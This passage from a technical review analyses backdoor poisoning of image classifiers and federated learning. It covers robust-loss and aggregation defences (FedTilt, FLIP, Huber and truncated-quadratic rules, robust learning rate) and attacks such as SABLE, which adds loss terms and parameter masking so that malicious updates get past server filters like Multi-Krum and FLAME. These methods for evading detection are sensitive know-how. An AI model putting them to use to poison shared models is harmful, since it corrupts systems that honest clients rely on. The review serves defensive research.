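| | Dynamics-aware loss | 92.42% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10, global | Cross-entropy | 93.46% | 68.16% |
| | Generalised cross-entropy | 92.37% | 38.55% |
| | Dynamics-aware loss | 92.33% | 29.50% |
| CIFAR-100, local | Cross-entropy | 73.95% | 96.07% |
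| | Generalised cross-entropy | 71.32% | 98.84% |
| | Dynamics-aware loss | 72.06% | 0.40% |
| CIFAR-100, global | Cross-entropy | 73.99% | 49.36% |
| | Generalised cross-entropy | 71.81% | 29.45% |
| | Dynamics-aware loss | 72.18% | 16.95% |

Their own dynamics-aware loss starts as generalised cross-entropy with a moderate $q$ and raises $q$ linearly to 1.5 by the end of training. For label noise on CIFAR-100, they started at 0.6. With that schedule, the pull of an example at $p=0.01$ falls from about 0.063 to 0.001, while the pull of an example at $p=0.9$ only falls from 0.094 to 0.085. The network can therefore learn difficult images early on, but later in training, images whose labels it still gives a low probability have almost no effect.

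Once $q$ passes 1, Li and colleagues add a second term, $-\log \max_j p_j$, and gradually increase its weight. This term is the cross-entropy with the model's most probable class as the label, so minimizing it makes the model more confident in its current prediction. It therefore counters the false label if the model still classifies a patched dog as a dog, but strengthens the backdoor if the model has already learned it.

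The paper doesn't state whether the backdoor test used the settings that Li and colleagues had tuned for label noise. If it did, generalised cross-entropy had a fixed $q$ of 0.7 on CIFAR-100, and the dynamics-aware loss was more lenient than that for about the first 17 of 150 passes. Yet the dynamics-aware loss finished with an ASR of 0.40%, compared with 98.84% for generalised cross-entropy. Neither a high $q$ nor the extra term is well suited to removing a backdoor that the model fits confidently, so the network had probably not yet learned the patch when the loss became strict. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that networks learn widely shared patterns first and memorise a rare trigger later.

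Generalised cross-entropy alone stopped the patch on CIFAR-10 but failed on CIFAR-100, and the reason is less clear. The tuned value of $q$ was 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. The 100 poisoned images also made up a much larger part of the target class on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class against 5,000 on CIFAR-10. Either difference could have made the model learn the trigger sooner, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't test the rising $q$ without the extra term, so it doesn't show how much each part of the dynamics-aware loss contributed.

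Within each dataset and trigger, though, the loss changed while the poisoned data stayed the same, which is strong evidence that the loss can determine whether a model learns a backdoor. Changing the loss lowered main-task accuracy by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-100. An attacker who chose generalised cross-entropy for stealth would have lost nearly the whole backdoor in one of the four settings and much of it in two others.

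### When the model does not fit the poison first

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* found that networks learn poisoned images almost immediately, while Li and colleagues say networks memorise them late. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) show in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that both can happen. They used CIFAR-10, with either 5% or 0.3% of the images poisoned, to test defences that assume the model learns poisoned images before clean ones.

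One of those defences, *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, was set to flag the 5% of training images with the lowest loss after ten passes through the data. With a patch trigger and 5% poison, it flagged 95% of the poisoned images. With 0.3% poison it flagged only 2% of them, less than the 5% expected from flagging images at random. With a faint high-frequency trigger, added without changing any labels, it flagged 93% at the higher poisoning rate and 1% at the lower.

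Differences in how often the trigger appears during training may explain much of the disagreement. The table gives rough counts for *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (10% poison), Guo and colleagues (5% and 0.3%) and Li and colleagues (0.2%, assuming 150 training passes, as in their label-noise tests).

| Poisoned share | Poisoned images per pass | Passes | Poisoned images seen in total | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
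| 10% | 5,000 | 2 | 10,000 | Loss near zero for six of nine attacks |
| 5% | 2,500 | 10 | 25,000 | Low loss exposed 95% of patched images |
| 0.3% | 150 | 10 | 1,500 | Low loss exposed 2% of patched images |
| 0.2% | 100 | 150 | 15,000 | Patch reached 99.91% ASR under cross-entropy |

The networks and learning rates differed, so the totals are only a rough comparison. Still, a model sees the trigger two-thirds as many times in two passes at 10% poison as in 150 passes at 0.2%. A model that seems to learn a backdoor quickly when measured in passes may therefore not seem quick when measured in poisoned images. With little poison, the model learns mainly from clean images for most of training before it becomes familiar with the trigger, and a loss that becomes strict during that time can prevent it from learning the backdoor.

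Correctly labelled images that carry the trigger, which Guo and colleagues call "cover samples", also slow the model's learning of the backdoor. A patched dog labelled "cat" teaches the model to rely on the patch, while one labelled "dog" teaches it to ignore the patch. Against AdapBlend, an attack that includes cover samples, the low-loss rule caught none of the poisoned images at either poisoning level. After ten training passes, the model tended to fit the clean images better than the poisoned ones.

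AdapBlend also uses different triggers in training and at test time, so cover samples may not explain all of this. In a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues added cover samples to the ordinary patch attack and trained with a filter that keeps only images whose labels match the model's predictions. The model learned the backdoor without cover samples, but when they were added, its loss stayed much higher on poisoned images than on clean ones. The filter contributed to this result, but both runs used it.

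An attack that starts slowly can still be strong. Without any defence, the patch at 0.3% poison reached an ASR of 99%, and AdapBlend reached 82% at the higher poisoning level and 51% at the lower one. However, adding cover samples to the high-frequency attack cut its ASR from 99% to 2%. That attack puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so the model can fit every label without using the trigger.

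Tang and colleagues had tried similar tactics against their honeypot, with less effect. When half of the triggered sentences kept their correct labels, ASR was 93.89% without the defence and 18.31% with it. With just enough poison to keep ASR above 90% without the defence, the honeypot cut it to 7.56%. The honeypot probably still works because the layers where it is placed carry so little information about sentiment that a trigger phrase remains the easiest thing to learn, even when its labels are inconsistent.

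A poisoned example can start as an outlier until the model learns to use its trigger as a shortcut. How soon this happens depends on the number of poisoned examples, how much the trigger stands out from the features the model is using, and whether other examples contradict the link between the trigger and its label.

### From one pool of data to a malicious client

A malicious client trains locally in the ordinary way on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, so the basic findings about such mixtures should carry over. A client that poisons more of its examples should learn the backdoor faster, and a distinctive patch should be easier to learn than a subtle trigger. Generalised cross-entropy should favour the poisoned examples once the client's copy of the model gives them a reasonably high $p$. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* treats federated attacks as a separate problem that needs different defences,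 but that distinction concerns who can see the data and doesn't conflict with these predictions.

The starting point is a bigger obstacle. The image experiments trained networks from scratch, whereas a malicious client that joins late receives a model that already fits clean images well and poisoned ones very badly. Under cross-entropy, the poisoned loss will probably still fall quickly because it starts so high, but it may not drop below the clean loss within a few passes. An outlier-suppressing loss should therefore hold back a late attacker more than the experiments from scratch suggest.

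A client also trains only briefly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 640 images and six passes for their image attack. If 20 in every 64 of those images are poisoned, the client's copy of the model processes poisoned images 1,200 times before the server averages it with the others. That is fewer times than in the 0.3% experiment of Guo and colleagues, but the share of poisoned images is about a hundred times larger, so the backdoor has much less competition from clean images. None of the non-federated studies combines a high share with so short a run, so they are not a reliable guide to which effect would be stronger.

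In federated learning, honest clients' correctly labelled green cars act as cover samples, but the malicious client never trains on them. Its local loss on green cars labelled "bird" can fall to almost zero, and averaging with the honest clients' updates can still remove the backdoor. The order in which a model fits its examples on one client is therefore a poor predictor of ASR in the shared model. Feng, Lai and colleagues identify lower attack success and damaged main-task accuracy as problems that federated backdoors have and local ones largely avoid.

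The result for the dynamics-aware loss is the hardest to transfer to federated learning, because the loss depends on a schedule that runs over all of training. If $q$ restarted at 0.6 and rose to 1.5 on every client in every round, the strict phase would begin after a few passes, perhaps before the client's copy had learned anything from the poisoned examples. If $q$ rose across rounds instead, a client that first relabelled its data near the end of training would be using $q=1.5$, where the pull of an example at $p=0.01$ is a thousand times weaker than under cross-entropy. Either version might stop an attacker who can only relabel data.

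## Robust losses used by honest clients and the server: FedTilt, FLIP and Huber aggregation

FedTilt changes both the loss clients train with and the loss the server minimises when it combines their models. Zhang and colleagues designed it mainly for fairness, meaning similar accuracy across clients and classes, but also to withstand corrupted data.

### FedTilt's three tilts

Tilting a loss changes how much its largest terms count. FedTilt does this in three places, starting with the server. If $d_k$ is the squared distance between client $k$'s model and the shared model, the server minimises

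$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} e^{t\, d_k}\right)$$

A tilt $t$ of zero gives the plain average. A positive tilt gives more weight to distant models, which pulls the shared model towards the clients it suits worst. A negative tilt gives distant models less weight. At $t=-1$, a model at squared distance 4 gets about a twentieth of the weight of one at squared distance 1. A negative tilt should therefore reduce the effect of the scaled updates used in model replacement, but it would also favour a malicious client whose update is smaller than the honest ones.

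Each client uses two more tilts, one across the examples within a class and one across classes. A negative tilt across examples gives less weight to the images the model fits worst in each class, while a positive tilt across classes gives the most weight to the class it fits worst. With both, a client can discount unusual images without neglecting a whole class. A negative tilt across classes concentrates training on the classes the model already fits well.

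FedTilt groups examples by their training label, so a dog image that contains the trigger and that an attacker has labelled "cat" is weighted against the client's real cats. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.01 on the dog and 0.9 on a real cat. Under cross-entropy, the dog has about ten times as much influence on the update as the cat. An example-level tilt of −0.1, which Zhang and colleagues chose for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, lowers that ratio only to about six. At −10, their choice for digits with added noise, the dog has almost no influence. At +1, their choice for clean CIFAR-10, it has about 900 times as much influence as the cat. A tilt chosen for fairness could therefore help an attacker who can only relabel data.

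In the main test of robustness, Zhang and colleagues corrupted 30% of the pixels in 30% of the training images in every round.

| Data | FedAvg, clean | FedAvg, corrupted | FedTilt, clean | FedTilt, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 95.69% | 95.60% | 98.53% | 98.46% |
| Clothing | 93.67% | 95.81% | 96.35% | 95.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.20% | 81.70% | 85.24% | 82.01% |

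FedTilt had higher accuracy than FedAvg in every row, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the corruption barely hurt FedAvg. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg lost half a point and FedTilt lost more than three. A negative example tilt could suppress poisoned examples, but the tilts used for corrupted digits and clothing were positive, at 1 and 10, which gives high-loss examples more weight. On clean data FedTilt gained about three points, though some of the gain may come from the personal model it also trains for each client.

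The outliers in these tests are ordinary images with damaged pixels or added noise, not poison or unusual honest data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 contains some photos far from the rest, and that this may be why a slightly negative example tilt worked best in one of their clean tests. Such photos are unusual honest data, and a loss that depends only on how well the model fits an example can't separate them from poison. The paper tests no backdoor attack and leaves stronger attacks to future work. Its convergence proof also assumes positive example and class tilts, so it doesn't cover the settings meant to suppress outliers.

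### FLIP: giving honest clients the missing examples

Honest clients hold no triggered images, so reweighting their data cannot teach the model to ignore a trigger. Zhang, Tao and colleagues, in *FLIP*, have them make such images instead. Each honest client looks for a small pattern that would make the model it received misclassify its images. If the shared model has a backdoor, that pattern should resemble the trigger. The client searches for a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to change, and a pattern $\delta$ to put there:

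$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\delta$$

In FLIP, each honest client minimises the cross-entropy of $x'$ with the suspected target label, plus a penalty on the size of the mask. It then adds the resulting pattern to its own images, keeps their correct labels, and trains on them alongside the clean ones. These images contradict the attacker's, which pair the trigger with the target label. Cross-entropy suits this training because a loss that suppresses outliers would reduce the influence of these images, which the model fits badly.

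With non-IID data, a client may have images of only one of the two classes. It then trains only in the direction from that class to the one it lacks.

In the third step, when the model is in use, the system does not classify any input whose highest predicted probability is below a threshold. The threshold is 0.3 for digits and clothing and 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

#### From cross-entropy to attack success

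FLIP comes with a mathematical analysis of a much simpler system: one honest client, one malicious client, and multi-class logistic regression, which is a network with a single layer. Let $a_j$ be the amount by which the honest client's extra training changes the logit of class $j$ on some input. Cross-entropy is $-z_y + \log\sum_i e^{z_i}$. The first term changes by $-a_y$. The sum in the second grows or shrinks by a factor between the smallest and largest $e^{a_j}$, so its logarithm changes by an amount between the smallest and largest $a_j$. The loss without the defence, $L$, and with it, $L'$, therefore satisfy

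$$\min_j a_j - a_y \;\le\; L' - L \;\le\; \max_j a_j - a_y$$

For triggered inputs, $y$ is the target label and the defender wants the loss to rise. Zhang, Tao and colleagues prove that the lower bound is at least zero if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one in every pixel. How close it must be depends on the real trigger, which an honest client doesn't know.

This guarantee is limited. The minimum runs over all classes, including the target, so the lower bound can't exceed zero when all the triggered inputs share one target label. It reaches zero only if the target's logit falls at least as far as every other logit. The theorem therefore shows at most that the defence won't reduce the backdoor's loss, not that it will increase it much. For clean inputs, the upper bound on the rise in loss may be large. The analysis also covers only a single step and treats the malicious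 update as fixed, whereas a real attacker would train on the hardened model in the next round.

The refusal threshold links loss to ASR. Suppose the extra training lowers the target label's probability on a triggered image from 0.95 to 0.28, and the nine other classes get 0.08 each. The loss rises from 0.05 to 1.27, but the target is still the most likely class, so the attack succeeds without a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the system rejects the image and the attack fails. The threshold also lowers main-task accuracy, because clean inputs that fall below it are rejected and count as errors.

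Zhang, Tao and colleagues tested this two-client system on handwritten digits. When the attacker took part in every round, FLIP reduced the attack success rate from 63.78% to 4.90%, but accuracy also fell from 83.03% to 80.76%.

#### What each part contributes

The main experiments used ordinary neural networks and non-IID data. Four of the ten clients in each round were malicious, which is a very high share. They began attacking after the model had converged. Each cell gives main-task accuracy, then ASR.

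| Defence | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.71% / 100% | 80.35% / 99.99% | 77.83% / 84.73% |
| Refusal only | 96.88% / 51.75% | 79.68% / 98.53% | 72.90% / 83.13% |
| Training only | 97.20% / 22.35% | 78.76% / 30.67% | 75.31% / 52.47% |
| Both (FLIP) | 96.62% / 1.93% | 72.99% / 17.65% | 71.28% / 22.90% |

Rejecting low-confidence predictions does little on clothing and CIFAR-10 without FLIP's training against reconstructed triggers, because the backdoored model gives its wrong answers with high confidence. The training does much more, but the model still classifies over half of the triggered CIFAR-10 images as the target class. The full method lowers accuracy by 2.1 points on digits, 7.4 on clothing and 6.6 on CIFAR-10. On clothing, the two parts used separately lower it by only 0.7 and 1.6 points. The training probably also reduces the model's confidence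 on clean images, so the threshold rejects more of them.

In the paper's own results, Krum held ASR to 0.14% on digits with higher accuracy than FLIP, and came close to FLIP on clothing, although the paper states that existing defences all fail against this attack. On CIFAR-10, Krum had an ASR of 18.79%, but main-task accuracy fell to 40.29%. When each attacker took part in only one round, several server rules that need less computation than FLIP did as well or better on CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean, for example, had an ASR of 5.81% and an accuracy of 79.95%, against 7.83% and 73.41% for FLIP.

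Zhang, Tao and colleagues also let the attackers reconstruct triggers themselves and add them to their poisoned data. ASR stayed below 20% on all three datasets, which they count as a failed attack, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 60.08%, 11 points below FLIP's result against the ordinary attack. The tests cover only fixed patches, and it is not obvious how a search for a small patch could find a semantic trigger such as a car being green.

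### A robust loss on updates

The server can treat a distant update much as an outlier-suppressing loss treats a badly fitted example. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, have the server choose the point that minimises the total Huber loss of its distances to the clients' gradients, weighted by how much data each client has. "Byzantine" describes clients that may send anything at all. For a gradient at distance $d$, the Huber loss is

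$$\phi(d) = \begin{cases} d^2/2 & \text{if } d \le T \\ T d - T^2/2 & \text{if } d > T \end{cases}$$

A very large threshold $T$ gives the plain average, and a very small one gives the geometric median. The table compares how strongly a vector at distance $d$ affects the result, ignoring the weighting by data.

| Server rule | Weight | Pull |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | $1$ | $d$ |
| Geometric median | $1/d$ | $1$ |
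| Huber | $1$ up to $T$, then $T/d$ | $d$ up to $T$, then $T$ |
| Truncated quadratic | $1$ up to $T$, then $0$ | $d$ up to $T$, then $0$ |

Zhao and colleagues set a smaller threshold $T$ for clients with more data, since an honest client with plenty of data should send an update close to the others. This also limits the benefit of lying about data size. In their test with unequal clients, $T$ was $2/\sqrt{n}$ for a client with $n$ examples, so claiming a hundred times as much data would increase the client's maximum influence only tenfold.

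#### Huber aggregation as clipping

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that the Huber rule is equivalent to an older one, centred clipping. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the centre, shortens each client's difference from it to at most $T$, and moves the guess by the average of the shortened differences. The slope of the Huber loss is this shortened difference, so each move is a step of gradient descent on that loss. Norm clipping is a single such step starting from the current shared model, so a server that clips updates is already using a robust loss.

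Capping a pull doesn't remove it. Suppose 20% of clients are malicious and all of them send far-off vectors in the same direction. Let $G$ be the typical distance of honest vectors from their own average. In the analysis by Wang, Sheng and colleagues, the clipping threshold depends on this spread and comes to $2G$ if the server starts at the true honest average. The first step then moves the result away from that average by $0.2 \times 2G = 0.4G$. According to their formula for where the process settles,

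$$\text{error}^2 = \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,G^2$$

when the malicious vectors all pull the same way and make up a share $\delta$ of the total. For $\delta = 0.2$ the error is about $0.58G$. It is zero if the honest clients all agree, and grows as their data become more different. The analysis by Zhao and colleagues points the same way: with non-IID clients, their error bound gains a term that grows with the malicious share and the differences between clients, and more data per client doesn't shrink it.

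The truncated-quadratic loss is flat beyond the threshold, so vectors beyond it don't affect the result. In the example above, the first step would leave the server exactly at the honest average. But the attackers could place their vectors just inside $2G$, where they get full weight, and the first step would again move the result by $0.4G$. Truncation therefore helps only against attackers who send conspicuously large vectors, and Wang, Sheng and colleagues prove the same worst-case error bound for both rules.

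#### The attacks behind the results

The experiments are consistent with this interpretation. The table shows main-task accuracy on handwritten digits with 20 clients, 7 of them malicious. Half of the training data was sorted by label before distribution so that the clients' data would differ.

| Attack | Huber | Truncated quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random Gaussian vectors | 96.63% | 96.63% |
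| Bit flipping | 9.82% | 95.40% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 81.45% | 96.48% |
| Label flipping | 86.87% | 96.75% |
| "A little is enough" | 94.33% | 91.54% |
| Mimic | 96.02% | 94.05% |

Truncation did slightly worse than Huber against the last two attacks, which send vectors smaller than the honest ones. Inner-product manipulation sends a multiple of the honest average, usually a tenth of it. Wang, Sheng and colleagues considered that too small to count as an outlier, so in this setting they enlarged it to between five and six times the average. This is a fair test of large disturbances, but it favors a rule that discards them.

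None of the six attacks is a backdoor. Label flipping comes closest, but the experiment measures overall accuracy, not how often the model gives an attacker's chosen answer. Zhao and colleagues tested reversed gradients, two attacks designed against other server rules and one designed against their own. Resistance to these attacks does not establish resistance to backdoors. The attacks are meant to ruin the model, so the server can defeat them by keeping its average roughly right. A backdoor leaves main-task accuracy intact and may need only small, steady changes to the model, like those made by the distance-limited attack in *Attack of the Tails*, which got past norm clipping. The clients in both papers also send a gradient or a running average of gradients, whereas a malicious client under FedAvg can take many local steps before sending its update.

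The choice of threshold matters even against attacks on accuracy. Luan and colleagues' correntropy rule also almost ignores distant vectors, but it scored only 12.85% against inner-product manipulation in the setting above. Wang, Sheng and colleagues attribute this to an unsuitable width for the region in which vectors keep most of their weight. In *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) report that clipping at a fixed length before robust aggregation helps against some attacks and is useless or harmful against others.

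It is hard to judge how much accuracy these rules lose without an attack, because the main comparisons in both papers take place under attack. Under random vectors, probably the mildest attack, the truncated rule reached 71.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the Huber rule 71.86%, with 4 of 25 clients malicious and 40% of the data sorted by label. Greater differences between clients had a modest effect on the truncated rule. With six malicious clients on digits, its worst accuracy over the six attacks fell from 93.42% to 92.07% as the sorted share rose from 50% to 70%. Those averages could still hide lower accuracy for particular clients, since a rule that gives zero weight to distant vectors can exclude an honest client with rare data, as Krum did in *Attack of the Tails*.

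### Reversing disputed parameters

*Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* proposes a defense that checks whether clients' updates disagree in direction, rather than whether any are unusual in size. For each parameter, the server counts how many updates raise it and how many lower it. If the difference between the two counts is below a threshold, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average update. In effect, this raises the average loss along these parameters, on the theory that a backdoor depends on changes that only the malicious clients support.

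The defence stopped the backdoor in its non-IID test on EMNIST digits. The server picked about 33 of 3,383 clients per round, about three of them malicious, and the trigger was a small plus sign meant to make the model classify 1s as 7s. With a threshold of 7, at least 20 of 33 clients had to agree on a direction, and the share of triggered 1s classified as 7s fell from 99.5% to 0%.

An attacker who expects the server to reverse its work might try reversing it first, by training on the negative of its usual loss. The paper tested this, and the backdoor succeeded on only 0.7% of triggered inputs with IID clothing images and 3% with the non-IID digits. The attack fails because the server flips the whole combined update, not just the malicious part, and only for parameters without enough agreement. Wherever honest clients agree strongly, nothing is flipped, and the attacker's negated update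 pushes the model away from the backdoor.

Negating the loss also makes the attacker conspicuous, because its updates became so large that the server had to clip them to keep the shared model from diverging. Under the negated loss, a poisoned example's effect on training grows towards its maximum as the model's probability for the target label falls, so training never settles. The test therefore rules out only simple negation combined with clipping. It provides little evidence about an attacker who picks a loss that keeps its updates in agreement with honest ones, although the paper argues that such a loss would also weaken the backdoor.

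The defence lowers main-task accuracy more when clients' data differ, probably because honest clients then disagree about more parameters and the server reverses useful learning. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.9% with IID clothing images, and from 98.5% to 95.2% with non-IID digits. When 20% of clients were malicious, the non-IID drop grew to 7.2 points, even though the server switched the defence on only near the end of training, and 4.3% of triggered inputs still reached the target. The defence is also sensitive to its threshold. In another non-IID run, the server switched the defence on after accuracy passed 97%. With a threshold of 7, backdoor success dropped from 99% to 2% but climbed back to 45% by round 500. Raising the threshold to 8 held it at 1.4%, with a final accuracy of 93.4%.

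## A loss that separates triggered from clean features: the SABLE attack

When a server filters out unusual updates, attackers have reason to train a model that has a strong backdoor but still resembles the honest ones. *Beyond Corner Patches*, by Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, presents one such attack, SABLE. The malicious client adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss, one acting on the network's internal features and one on the client's distance from the shared model. It also limits changes to important parameters. SABLE raised the attack success rate by up to 35 points over plain relabelling, but the gains came mainly under two of the five server rules, and the two attacks differ in several ways.

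### Matched photographs with and without the trigger

SABLE's triggers are objects that could really be in the scene. In one task people wear sunglasses, and in the other a small blue cap sits above a stop sign. The attackers add these objects with MGIE, an image-editing model that follows written instructions, and discard edits with obvious flaws. In principle, someone could activate the backdoor by putting on sunglasses in front of a camera. But the test images were also edited, so the experiments don't show how well real sunglasses would work.

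Editing gives the attacker the same photo with and without the trigger. The clean version keeps its correct label and the edited version gets the target label. The person, pose and background are the same in both, so only the sunglasses can explain the different labels. With unmatched photos, the model might partly learn accidental differences between the clean and poisoned groups. Each malicious client also holds some clean and some edited images without their counterparts.

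### What each term does

The full loss is

$$L_{\text{mal}} = L_{\text{pair}} + L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{trig}} + \lambda_{\text{sep}} L_{\text{sep}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}} L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first three terms are average cross-entropies on the pairs, the unpaired clean images and the unpaired triggered images. As in the basic two-part objective, the clean images protect main-task accuracy and the triggered ones teach the backdoor.

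This grouping can change the backdoor weight. Half of the pair term comes from triggered images, so when a batch contains all three kinds of data, triggered images get 1.5 of the 3 units of weight, or half the total, however few there are. If a client mixed 300 triggered images with 700 clean ones and took a single average, the triggered images would get only 0.3 of the total. Adding three averages also makes the loss up to three times as large as a single average, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate.

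The separation term acts on the features $\phi(x)$, the numbers that the network passes to its last layer. For a clean image $x_c$ and its triggered version $x_t$,

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \max\left(0,\; \delta - \lVert \phi(x_t) - \phi(x_c) \rVert^2\right)$$

A natural trigger such as sunglasses looks different from photo to photo, and the network may represent a face almost the same way with or without it. The separation term is meant to prevent this. With a margin $\delta$ of 4, it pushes the two feature vectors apart until the distance between them is 2.

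The push on each vector has length $2d$, where $d$ is the current distance between them, so it is weakest when the vectors nearly coincide and separation is most needed. It also moves the clean image's features as strongly as the triggered ones, which could harm ordinary classification. The push has no preferred direction, so only cross-entropy moves the triggered image towards the target class.

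Cross-entropy on the pairs already forces some separation. Let $a_t$ and $a_y$ be the last layer's weight vectors for the target and the true class. Adding the trigger changes the gap between their logits by $(a_t - a_y)\cdot(\phi(x_t)-\phi(x_c))$, so the distance between the feature vectors must be at least the size of that change divided by $\lVert a_t - a_y\rVert$. In a two-class case, if the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean photo and the target class 0.9 on the triggered one, the gap changes by about 4.4. If $\lVert a_t - a_y\rVert = 1$, the squared distance is then at least 19, and a separation term with a smaller margin has no effect. The term can therefore help the model learn the backdoor early in training, but it may be redundant later. The paper doesn't report the margin it used.

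The last term is the average squared change in the model's parameters:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2}{P}$$

$w$ is the client's model, $w_t$ is the shared model it received, and $P$ is the number of trainable parameters. Like the anomaly penalty of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, this term should stop the server from rejecting the update as an outlier.

SABLE also weakens changes to the parameters that matter most for clean data. This masking step comes from *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), in which the attacker avoids the parameters that honest clients changed most in the previous round, because honest training would soon overwrite a backdoor stored there. In a next-word task, the backdoor stayed above 50% accuracy for 67 rounds after the attacker left, compared with 11 without masking. SABLE's attackers never leave, so its experiments don't measure how long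 the backdoor would last after they left.

### Results on faces and traffic signs

Eight clients, two of them malicious, held non-IID data and made one pass over it in every round. For the first task, each client had 1,000 photos from CelebA, a celebrity-face dataset, and the model had to classify hair as black, blond, brown or grey. Each malicious client had 300 photos with added sunglasses, all labelled "black". For the second task, each client had 500 images from GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset, and each malicious client relabelled 100 edited stop signs as a sign about priority.

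The baseline adapts the attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues by setting the scaling factor to 1, which reduces model replacement to plain relabelling. It has no separation term, distance penalty or masking. Each cell gives main-task accuracy, then ASR, in per cent. FilterFL is a defence that tries to isolate what the updates add to the model and exclude the parts that look like a backdoor.

| Server rule | Faces, ResNet-18: baseline | SABLE | Faces, VGG-16: baseline | SABLE | Signs, VGG-16: baseline | SABLE |
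| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 85.2 / 77.2 | 84.5 / 81.3 | 87.0 / 91.6 | 87.0 / 91.7 | 94.45 / 96.6 | 97.35 / 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 87.5 / 80.0 | 85.1 / 86.5 | 80.5 / 84.7 | 80.5 / 83.6 | 97.05 / 97.8 | 96.6 / 99.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 89.9 / 52.1 | 79.5 / 84.5 | 79.4 / 79.1 | 80.9 / 94.5 | 96.65 / 63.4 | 92.45 / 98.4 |
| FLAME | 81.2 / 59.3 | 83.7 / 59.8 | 81.3 / 70.3 | 79.5 / 80.2 | 96.55 / 98.8 | 96.65 / 99.4 |
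| FilterFL | 86.3 / 62.1 | 82.6 / 87.8 | 91.3 / 57.6 | 90.8 / 78.1 | 73.8 / 89.8 | 72.85 / 90.0 |

Under plain averaging, SABLE's ASR was 0.1 to 4.1 points higher than the baseline's. Under the trimmed mean, it ranged from 1.1 points lower to 6.5 points higher. Most of these differences are about the size of the variation within each result. For ResNet-18 under plain averaging, for example, the standard deviations were 4.8 and 6.3 points. These standard deviations are taken over the last ten rounds of runs with several random seeds. Neighbouring rounds of the same run tend to be similar, so a new run could differ by more.

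SABLE's large gains came under Multi-Krum (15 to 35 points) and under FilterFL on faces (20 to 26 points). Its gain was small under plain averaging, which accepts every update. This suggests that SABLE's loss does little to strengthen the backdoor itself. It more probably helps malicious updates get past the filter. The paper doesn't report the share of malicious updates that each rule accepted, which would test this directly.

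SABLE's success under Multi-Krum sometimes came with lower main-task accuracy. With ResNet-18 on faces, accuracy was 10.4 points lower than under the baseline attack, and on traffic signs it was 4.2 points lower. One possible reason is that Multi-Krum keeps a fixed number of updates, so every malicious update it accepts displaces an honest one. With non-IID data, the client whose update is displaced may hold many of the examples of some class.

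### How much of the gain comes from the loss

No experiment removes SABLE's components one at a time. The closest test varied the weights of the separation term and the distance penalty. ASR rose as either weight went from small to moderate and fell at larger values, while main-task accuracy stayed fairly steady. This is some evidence that both terms matter. But the test used the trimmed mean, where SABLE's advantage on the same task was only 6.5 points, so it can't explain the 32-point gain under Multi-Krum.

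The paper also plots the features of a network trained under Multi-Krum. More of the triggered photos lie among photos of the target class with SABLE than with the baseline, which the paper attributes to the separation term and the distance penalty. However, SABLE also had a higher ASR in that setting (84.5%, against 52.1% for the baseline), and any attack that makes the model classify more triggered photos as "black" would probably move more of their features towards that class.

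The distance penalty may be too small to explain how SABLE gets past Multi-Krum, which selects updates by distance. The only published weight for the penalty, in the follow-up study *Color Matters*, is $10^{-6}$. The penalty is also averaged over all of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million parameters. For an update of length 10, the average squared change is about $9\times10^{-6}$, so the weighted penalty is roughly $10^{-11}$. By comparison, cross-entropy on one poisoned image at $p=0.01$ is 4.6. If the main experiments used a similar weight and the formula as printed, the penalty had practically no influence on training.

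A heavier penalty can work. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) tested the parts of a similar loss separately. The malicious client first trains a clean model on its own data, then trains a backdoored model with penalties for differing from the clean one in distance and in direction. For a difference of length 10, the distance penalty would be 10, about a trillion times SABLE's. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, the main task was CIFAR-10, and the backdoor made the model give the target label to pictures of handwritten digits. The table shows the share of malicious updates that each server rule accepted.

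| Malicious client's training | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy only | 5.50% | 4.50% |
| With distance penalty | 61.75% | 20.75% |
| With direction penalty | 29.00% | 71.75% |
| With both penalties | 60.50% | 63.25% |
| With *Neurotoxin*'s masking instead | 44.75% | 68.75% |

This is strong evidence that changing the loss alone can get malicious updates past a filter. The distance penalty worked best against Multi-Krum, which measures distance, and the direction penalty worked best against FLAME, which compares angles. As Multi-Krum accepted more malicious updates, the share of honest updates it accepted fell from 61% to 47%. This drop fits the explanation for SABLE's lower main-task accuracy.

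Masking alone also got almost half of the malicious updates past Multi-Krum, so it could account for much of SABLE's gain without any change to the loss. But masking got even more updates past FLAME, and SABLE gained only half a point there with ResNet-18. Digits also differ far more from ordinary training images than sunglasses do, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

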